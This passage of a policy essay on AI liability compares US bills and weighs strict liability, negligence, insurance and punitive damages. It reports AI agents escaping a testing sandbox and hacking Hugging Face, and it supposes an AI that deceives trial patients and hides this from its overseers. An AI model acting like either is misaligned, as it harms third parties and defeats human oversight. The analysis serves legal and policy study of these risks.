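| AI LEAD Act (Dick Durbin, Democrat, and Josh Hawley, Republican) | Product liability, with a reasonable-care test for design claims | Individuals, groups of victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general | Harm from an AI system to a business or consumer | Introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2025 and sent to the Judiciary Committee |
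| RISE Act (Cynthia Lummis, Republican) | Immunity for developers that meet disclosure conditions, unless they were reckless | Creates no new right to sue and blocks some claims under state law | Errors that arise when professionals use AI in serving clients | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Chris Murphy, Democrat) | Failure to install reasonable safeguards, for developers; knowing recklessness, for operators | The US attorney general and state attorneys general, and probably hacking victims | Damage or loss from hacking by AI agents | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
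| CLAIM Act (Lori Trahan, Democrat) | Liability even if the developer took reasonable care | People whom a developer's agents harm | Harm that AI agents cause | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, settling by statute the question in *Garcia*. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement of the bill, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child. The comparison makes the bill sound stricter than it is. Liability for a toy's manufacturing defect is strict, but a chatbot's harmful advice usually raises a question of design, and the bill would require anyone bringing a design claim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

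Developers would also be liable for inadequate warnings, for broken promises about the product, and for products that are unreasonably dangerous or defective. The last ground may leave some room for strict liability. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the section-by-section summary by Durbin and Hawley, describes several other rules that favour claimants. They would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Contract terms that waive their rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. The act would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, and states could give victims stronger protection.

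A deployer would normally be liable only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts, the victim could sue the deployer instead. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but would get little from a bankrupt company. This rule would help victims who couldn't collect from the developer, at the expense of businesses that may have done nothing wrong. It would also give those businesses a reason to avoid financially weak developers. Foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits on their behalf.

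Lummis's RISE Act would create a safe harbour for AI developers that publish technical information about their models and tell professionals about known limitations. If a doctor used such a developer's tool and it misread a scan, the patient could still sue the doctor, but not the developer. The reasoning is that a trained professional who knows a tool's weaknesses can catch its errors. That is plausible when the doctor can check the scan, but much less so when the doctor uses the tool because it detects things that doctors miss.

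The RISE Act's immunity would protect a careless developer but not a reckless one, and the bill would still allow state-law claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The act therefore encourages disclosure by giving up part of the deterrent that negligence law already provides, and states could not restore that deterrent for the claims the act blocks.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The two proposals of October 2026 respond to a newer problem, AI agents that break into computer systems without being told to. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that a swarm of AI agents had hacked into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents had carried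 out the attack.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires proof of intent, a standard that is hard to apply when no human intended the attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He thought state tort and consumer protection law could still support civil claims, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

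Hawley, who chaired the hearing, proposed a less demanding bill. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law to make operators liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or should have known, that their agents were capable of hacking. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability.

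The test for developers is close to negligence, and stricter than the "reckless design" that Hawley described when he previewed the bill, since a developer can be careless without being reckless. The hacking law already lets some victims sue, so the amendment would probably help them as well as public officials. It is less clear whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, but in a press release that Targeted News Service carried the same day, Murphy wrote only of announcing it.

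Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act goes furthest. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties that had no dealings with the developer to sue. Weil's phishing victims and Hugging Face are both third parties in this sense. In a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute has proposed a related rule for the states that would bar developers from arguing in their defense that a model had acted on its own.

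The four proposals would treat a break-in like the one at Hugging Face very differently:

- Under the CLAIM Act, Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI had been careless.
- Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, the case would turn on whether the testing environment was a reasonable safeguard. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities, so it could hardly argue that it had no reason to know of them.
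- Under the AI LEAD Act, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI had designed the models without reasonable care. The act's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, so it might close the gap that Porcaro identified for models that nobody has yet sold.
- The RISE Act would make no difference, because no professional was using the models to serve a client.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

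The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. According to Stanciuc, he and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

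Bessent's argument depends on existing law making the creators liable, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Porcaro pointed out that none of the three liability rules clearly covers the Hugging Face break-in. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Anyone who agrees with Bessent that creators should pay has a reason to support something like the CLAIM Act, which would change the law so that they do.

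Few Republicans have taken that step. At Hawley's hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed staying ahead of China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards, according to Roll Call. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, promoted a different bill he had sponsored with Hawley, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. On the day Trahan released her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

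On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Those are the usual elements of a negligence argument. SB 1047 would have given the state an explicit duty of care to rely on, at least for models above its thresholds, but SB 53 contains no such duty. The suit is therefore an early test of Bessent's claim that existing law is enough, and the courts may address that question before Congress does.

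## Would liability slow useful AI, and could it prevent a catastrophe?

The court hearing California's suit against OpenAI has to apply existing law, but legislatures could choose a tougher rule. Some critics object that a tougher rule would slow useful AI, and others that it would do little to prevent the worst disasters.

### State laws, small firms and contracts

In 2025, Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, defended a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. As Weil summarises the argument, Frazier fears that dozens of differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers. Frazier also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming, and doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply it consistently.

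Weil replies that the basics of negligence vary little between states, and that strict liability has no compliance rules to vary, because the developer pays for the harm regardless of the precautions it took. This slightly overstates the case, since states could still disagree about which company counts as the developer, whether purely financial losses qualify and how large an award may be. But these differences would change what a developer pays without requiring it to build a different model for each state.

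Weil also draws the opposite conclusion from unsettled norms, that they favor liability over regulation. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, whereas liability costs developers little if AI turns out to be safe and a great deal if it doesn't. Frazier's worry about small firms is harder to dismiss, because defending a lawsuit can cost a start-up as much as it costs Google. SB 1047 would have avoided most of that problem by covering only very expensive models.

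The policy writer Dean Ball would limit or remove most tort liability for developers of general-purpose models and rely more on contracts. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he notes that contracts were long the main way of deciding who was liable. A hospital buying a diagnostic model, for example, could agree with the developer on who pays for which errors, and the price would reflect that agreement. Ball also distrusts juries on technical questions and expects lawyers to stretch any law about catastrophes to cover ordinary accidents.

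Contracts offer much less protection to people who never signed one. Dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor, as Weil points out, but the victims of a phishing agent are not customers and have no such option. Ball accepts that contracts do not deal with catastrophes.

### Benefits that a developer cannot charge for

In the earlier example, a developer that has installed safeguard A expects to earn $12 million by releasing an AI agent, and the release exposes other people to an expected loss of $20 million. If the release also brings the public $15 million of benefits that the developer cannot capture, it is worth a net $7 million to society. The developer would release the agent under negligence but not under strict liability, which would leave it with an expected loss of $8 million.

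The subsidies that Weil recommends could solve this problem. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to subsidise AI development. In the example, any subsidy above $8 million would make the release worthwhile, and the developer would still have to pay for accidents.

This works for a single decision whose benefits somebody has measured, but not for the countless small decisions about a model's answers that worry Ramakrishnan. Weil is more convincing when he says that forcing developers to bear their risks will often lead them to make a product safer rather than abandon it, though how often that happens is an empirical question.

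### Evidence from other industries

The clearest evidence that liability can harm innovation comes from medical implants. Around 1990 the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in it. Suppliers of such materials suddenly faced a much greater risk of being sued over implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the change. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of materials did not change significantly.

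Like those materials, a general-purpose AI model goes into many other companies' products. A developer that earned little from hospitals might stop serving them if each sale exposed it to large claims. But the suppliers faced liability for implants that other companies had designed, so the study is better evidence against holding AI developers liable for deployers' mistakes than against holding them liable for harm caused by faults in their own models. The study also measures innovation by counting patents, and some of the lost inventions may have been unsafe.

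Other studies suggest that liability can encourage innovation. In an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that state laws limiting the liability of healthcare providers were associated with less patenting of medical devices, presumably because doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less need of safer equipment. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared the liability costs of American manufacturers with their research spending. They estimated that at the average level of liability, those costs raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%, but that at very high levels the effect was negative.

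Vaccines may be an example of liability at that high end. Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits probably drove some manufacturers out of the market or reduced production, and cites research by the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom showing that after Congress shielded manufacturers, vaccine research flourished, regulators approved several new vaccines, and prices partly stabilised.

Nobody has measured where AI falls on Viscusi and Moore's curve. Big US technology companies are spending more than $700 billion on AI this year, according to a Bloomberg report that Ramakrishnan cites, so ordinary damages awards are unlikely to slow the whole industry. But they could drive developers out of uses where accidents are frequent and profits are small, possibly including medical advice.

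### A developer that cannot pay

The example so far assumes that the developer could pay for a $1 billion accident. The largest AI companies could, but many smaller ones could not, and the damages from the worst disasters would exceed any company's assets. A developer that cannot pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. It has too little reason to prevent the accident, because it cannot lose more than it has.

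Suppose the developer has only $500 million. If it skips safeguard A, it saves $20 million and earns $32 million before any damages, but it has a 5% chance of an accident that costs it everything, for an expected loss of $25 million. Safeguard A lowers that chance to 2% and the expected loss to $10 million.

| Developer's choice | Earnings before damages | Expected profit under strict liability | Expected profit under negligence |
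|---|---|---|---|
| Skip safeguard A | $32 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| Install safeguard A | $12 million | $2 million | $12 million |

Under strict liability, the developer skips the safeguard because it costs $20 million and reduces the damages it expects to pay by only $15 million. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so it installs the safeguard, spending $20 million to avoid all $25 million in expected damages.

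The choice matters a great deal to everyone else. If the public still gains $15 million from the release, the release is worth $7 million to society with safeguard A, but does $3 million more harm than good without it. The developer releases the agent without safeguard A anyway, so strict liability loses its main advantage over negligence, which was that it stopped releases whose risks outweigh their benefits.

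Negligence doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer would still skip the safeguard if it had less than $400 million at stake. Strict liability needs about $667 million at stake to produce the right choice. Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about far larger sums. A developer worth less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model, one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the damage occurred, strict liability would cost the developer everything it owns either way, so it would choose whichever release was more profitable.

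The example also assumes that courts can tell careful developers from careless ones. If a careless developer has more than a one-in-five chance of escaping liability, skipping the safeguard becomes more profitable under negligence as well. Courts are likely to make such mistakes while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging, a difficulty that Axios notes. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without understanding the software, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Such inferences help with obvious failures, but much less with disputes over whether a developer that spent a year on safety testing should have spent two.

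Real companies have other reasons to be careful. Managers do not want to lose their jobs and reputations in a bankruptcy, and Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the reputational damage from lawsuits deterred companies more than the financial cost did. He also thinks a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers more influence, because they can tell its leaders that good safety practice offers some protection from ruin. They could not tell them that under strict liability.

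### Harm without a defendant, and lawsuits that come too late

Liability also depends on identifying the company responsible. According to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI had control of those agents, but someone who attacks a company with a freely downloadable model may leave no sign of which model they used.

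Eric Alston of the University of Wyoming considers still harder cases in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026). Many agents may each behave innocuously and cause harm only through their interaction, or the person who deployed an agent may be anonymous, penniless or out of the courts' reach. Alston proposes automatic penalties backed by a bond, so that nobody has to find a solvent defendant after the harm. Somebody would have to make operators post the bond beforehand, so the proposal is at least partly advance regulation.

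Some harm can be traced to a company that could not plausibly be sued for it. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that Chinese developers learn from. OpenAI, now under more competitive pressure, takes less care and releases a system that injures people. No court would make Meta pay for those injuries. Weil also accepts that tort law cannot deal with political disinformation.

Even when the defendant is known, lawsuits are slow. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told a Senate hearing in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. Weil answers that companies respond to the damages they expect, so a distant judgment can still influence them today, as long as the law is clear. He would therefore rather have legislatures set the rules than wait for judges to do it.

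But waiting for a judgment can itself create danger. A developer that has caused a ruinous accident may know years in advance that it will go bankrupt. Ramakrishnan points out that it then has little left to lose, and might take on a faster, riskier project in the hope of earning enough to survive. And after a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts to enforce a judgment, or nobody alive to sue.

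### Why a developer might avoid looking for risks

Ramakrishnan's most troubling argument is that liability can discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. A test that reveals a risk may later help a victim prove causation. It also shows that the developer knew of the risk, which can expose the developer to punitive damages, awarded beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. Developers also have a reason to test, because they can cite testing as evidence of care. Regulators require the makers of many other dangerous products to test them and disclose the results, but AI developers face much less pressure to do so. Society also depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks, because they have most of the expertise.

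Strict liability would not remove the problem, because juries would probably still award higher damages against a company that knew of the danger. Strict liability could also encourage developers to publish models for anyone to download. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps records that could prove the model's part in an attack, but it has no such records if it publishes the model. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a jury might find the publication careless.

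Lawsuits bring some information to light. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private suits have helped to start car recalls, and families suing OpenAI over suicides have alleged that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. But a lawsuit can uncover only what a company already knows or has recorded, and nobody yet knows most of the risks of advanced AI.

Legislatures could penalize developers for staying ignorant of harm. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or that don't use independent auditors. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such auditors could be personally liable. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach of giving developers immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. Immunity would make it safer for developers to disclose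 problems, but it would also remove much of their financial reason to act on what the audits found. The report also discusses no-fault compensation, which would pay victims quickly without establishing who was to blame.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it, since no court can collect damages for the largest disasters. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, recruits patients by deception and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would also receive $20 million in punitive damages, a hundredth of that sum.

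US courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the victim's loss. Here the ratio would be 200 to 1. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil admits that his changes are "big asks" of judges and that legislation is more likely to achieve them. But judges' reluctance to approve large ratios rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, so a statute might not overcome it.

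A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. If it had chosen 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates, at least implicitly, and before an accident has provided any evidence. That is a good answer to anyone who prefers regulation because it seems more precise.

A more serious weakness is that the remedy depends on a timely warning. The $2 billion award makes the developer bear the full risk only if an accident is certain to reveal that risk. If the chance of such an accident were 10%, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to rise to $20 billion, which many developers could not pay. The developer with $500 million could not pay even the original $2 billion.

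Weil acknowledges that his remedy works poorly if warnings are unlikely. A developer might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. To avoid rewarding this, Weil would allow punitive damages only where the best ways of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. He still supports liability, and in October he called for legal changes that would make companies liable for both their systems' conduct and catastrophic risks, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026).

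### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem without waiting for a warning. If strict liability applied and the $500 million developer had to insure against the full $1 billion loss, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $50 million without safeguard A and $20 million with it. The $30 million saving would cover the cost of the safeguard. The developer would still not release the agent, because even the lower premium exceeds its $12 million profit. Insurance would thus give this developer the same incentives that strict liability gives a rich one, including the incentive to withhold some releases that would benefit the public.

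Weil favours an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself could not deploy the model. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) similarly recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, alongside strict liability for some harms. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance would probably not work without liability, because a company has little reason to insure against damages it will never owe.

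Insurers may not want to cover AI liability. In a technology newsletter article, *No Section 230 for AI. Enter the Insurers*, Parekh (2026) reported that insurers were pulling back and that AI policies provided between $9 million and $50 million of cover. The largest of those policies would pay for a twentieth of the damage from the accident in the example. A law requiring full cover today might amount to a ban for any developer without enormous reserves.

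The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage. In the US, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear operators' liability and requires them to insure up to the cap, while the public in effect bears the risk of larger losses. Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes a similar scheme for AI. Frontier developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to insure against that liability. Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators by modelling the risks, monitoring developers, advising them on safety and lobbying for stricter rules.

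A $500 million cap would give every developer the same incentives as the one with only $500 million, so none of them would install safeguard A. For developers to install it, the cap would have to be at least $667 million, and the insurer would have to charge less to those that did. An insurer can do this only if it can inspect the models and judge which safeguards work. Insurers have plenty of car claims to learn from, but no claims from AI catastrophes.

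Weil opposes the nuclear model because, he argues, engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore thinks developers should keep bearing the risk of the very worst outcomes. But a developer cannot pay for a loss greater than its assets, whether or not the law caps its liability, so a high cap with compulsory insurance could deter more than unlimited liability for damages that nobody can collect. Trout does not offer the nuclear model as a substitute for regulation.

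### Can liability replace advance regulation?

Weil comes closest to saying that liability could prevent a catastrophe. He wants it at the centre of AI governance, with other measures to fill the gaps. He argues that regulators know less about frontier models than developers do, and that they are good at enforcing established safety practices but poor at making companies invent better ones. In his view, a developer that must pay for every accident has a reason to keep looking for better practices.

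He acknowledges that liability leaves large gaps. He accepts that there may be a case for directly regulating the open publication of models. He would also consider prescriptive security rules combined with government help, because a private company may be unable to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, however much it would owe afterwards. A US court's judgment also has little effect on a developer in a country that will not enforce it.

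In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports liability but objects to investors and officials who use it as an argument against regulation. He points out that aviation has both, and he does not believe flying would be safe without rules. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who says that cars, drugs and financial services also combine liability with government standards, verification and incident reporting.

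Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about the balance between liability and regulation. In a 2024 newspaper article he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed rules might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that they are emerging. He argues that liability cannot adequately deter harm that would bankrupt a developer, and that it can discourage the research needed to understand that harm. He therefore wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check compliance before anyone is hurt.
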